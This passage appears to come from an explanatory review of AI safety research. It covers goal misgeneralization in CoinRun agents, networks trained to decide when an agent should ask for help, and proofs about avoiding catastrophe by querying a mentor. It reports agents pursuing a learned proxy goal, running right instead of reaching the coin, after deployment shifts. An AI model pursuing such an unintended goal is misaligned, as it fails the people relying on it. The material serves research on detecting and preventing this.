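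The agent's internal features may not even contain the information needed to decide when to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the new levels to make this decision. The network given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay, and seemed unable to tell where the coin was. In training, the agent never needed to represent the coin because running right always led to it. A detector that relies only on the agent's features cannot use information they lack, which was also the problem with the summaries that hid a wrong variance.

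The study by Danesh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Among the networks trained on the new tasks, those given raw observations did better in 15 of 19 environments than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities. A detector for such shifts probably needs to process the raw input itself.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk of goal misgeneralization as greatest when distinguishing levels are almost absent from training but common after deployment. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the learned goal there gives a clearly worse result than pursuing the true one. Even a modest number of these levels in training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

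A meta-learner that predicts rewards, as VariBAD and MIER do, might have an advantage over these agents, because a missing reward would produce a prediction error. In CoinRun, however, this error would occur only when the agent reached the far wall, which would also be too late.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Asking for help late is acceptable if the agent can try again. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the case in which it can't. In each round, the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximize the product of these chances. Even a 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

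They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class of policies that the agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur, then an algorithm exists whose rate of asking and loss relative to the mentor both shrink towards zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for environments with infinitely many possible states, where the agent's actions permanently change its situation.

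The 2025 result depends on a suitable measure of similarity between states, because the agent applies what it has learned in one state to similar ones. If similarity were measured with the CoinRun agent's features, a level with the coin in the middle could look the same as a level with the coin at the end, and the agent would then not ask for help.
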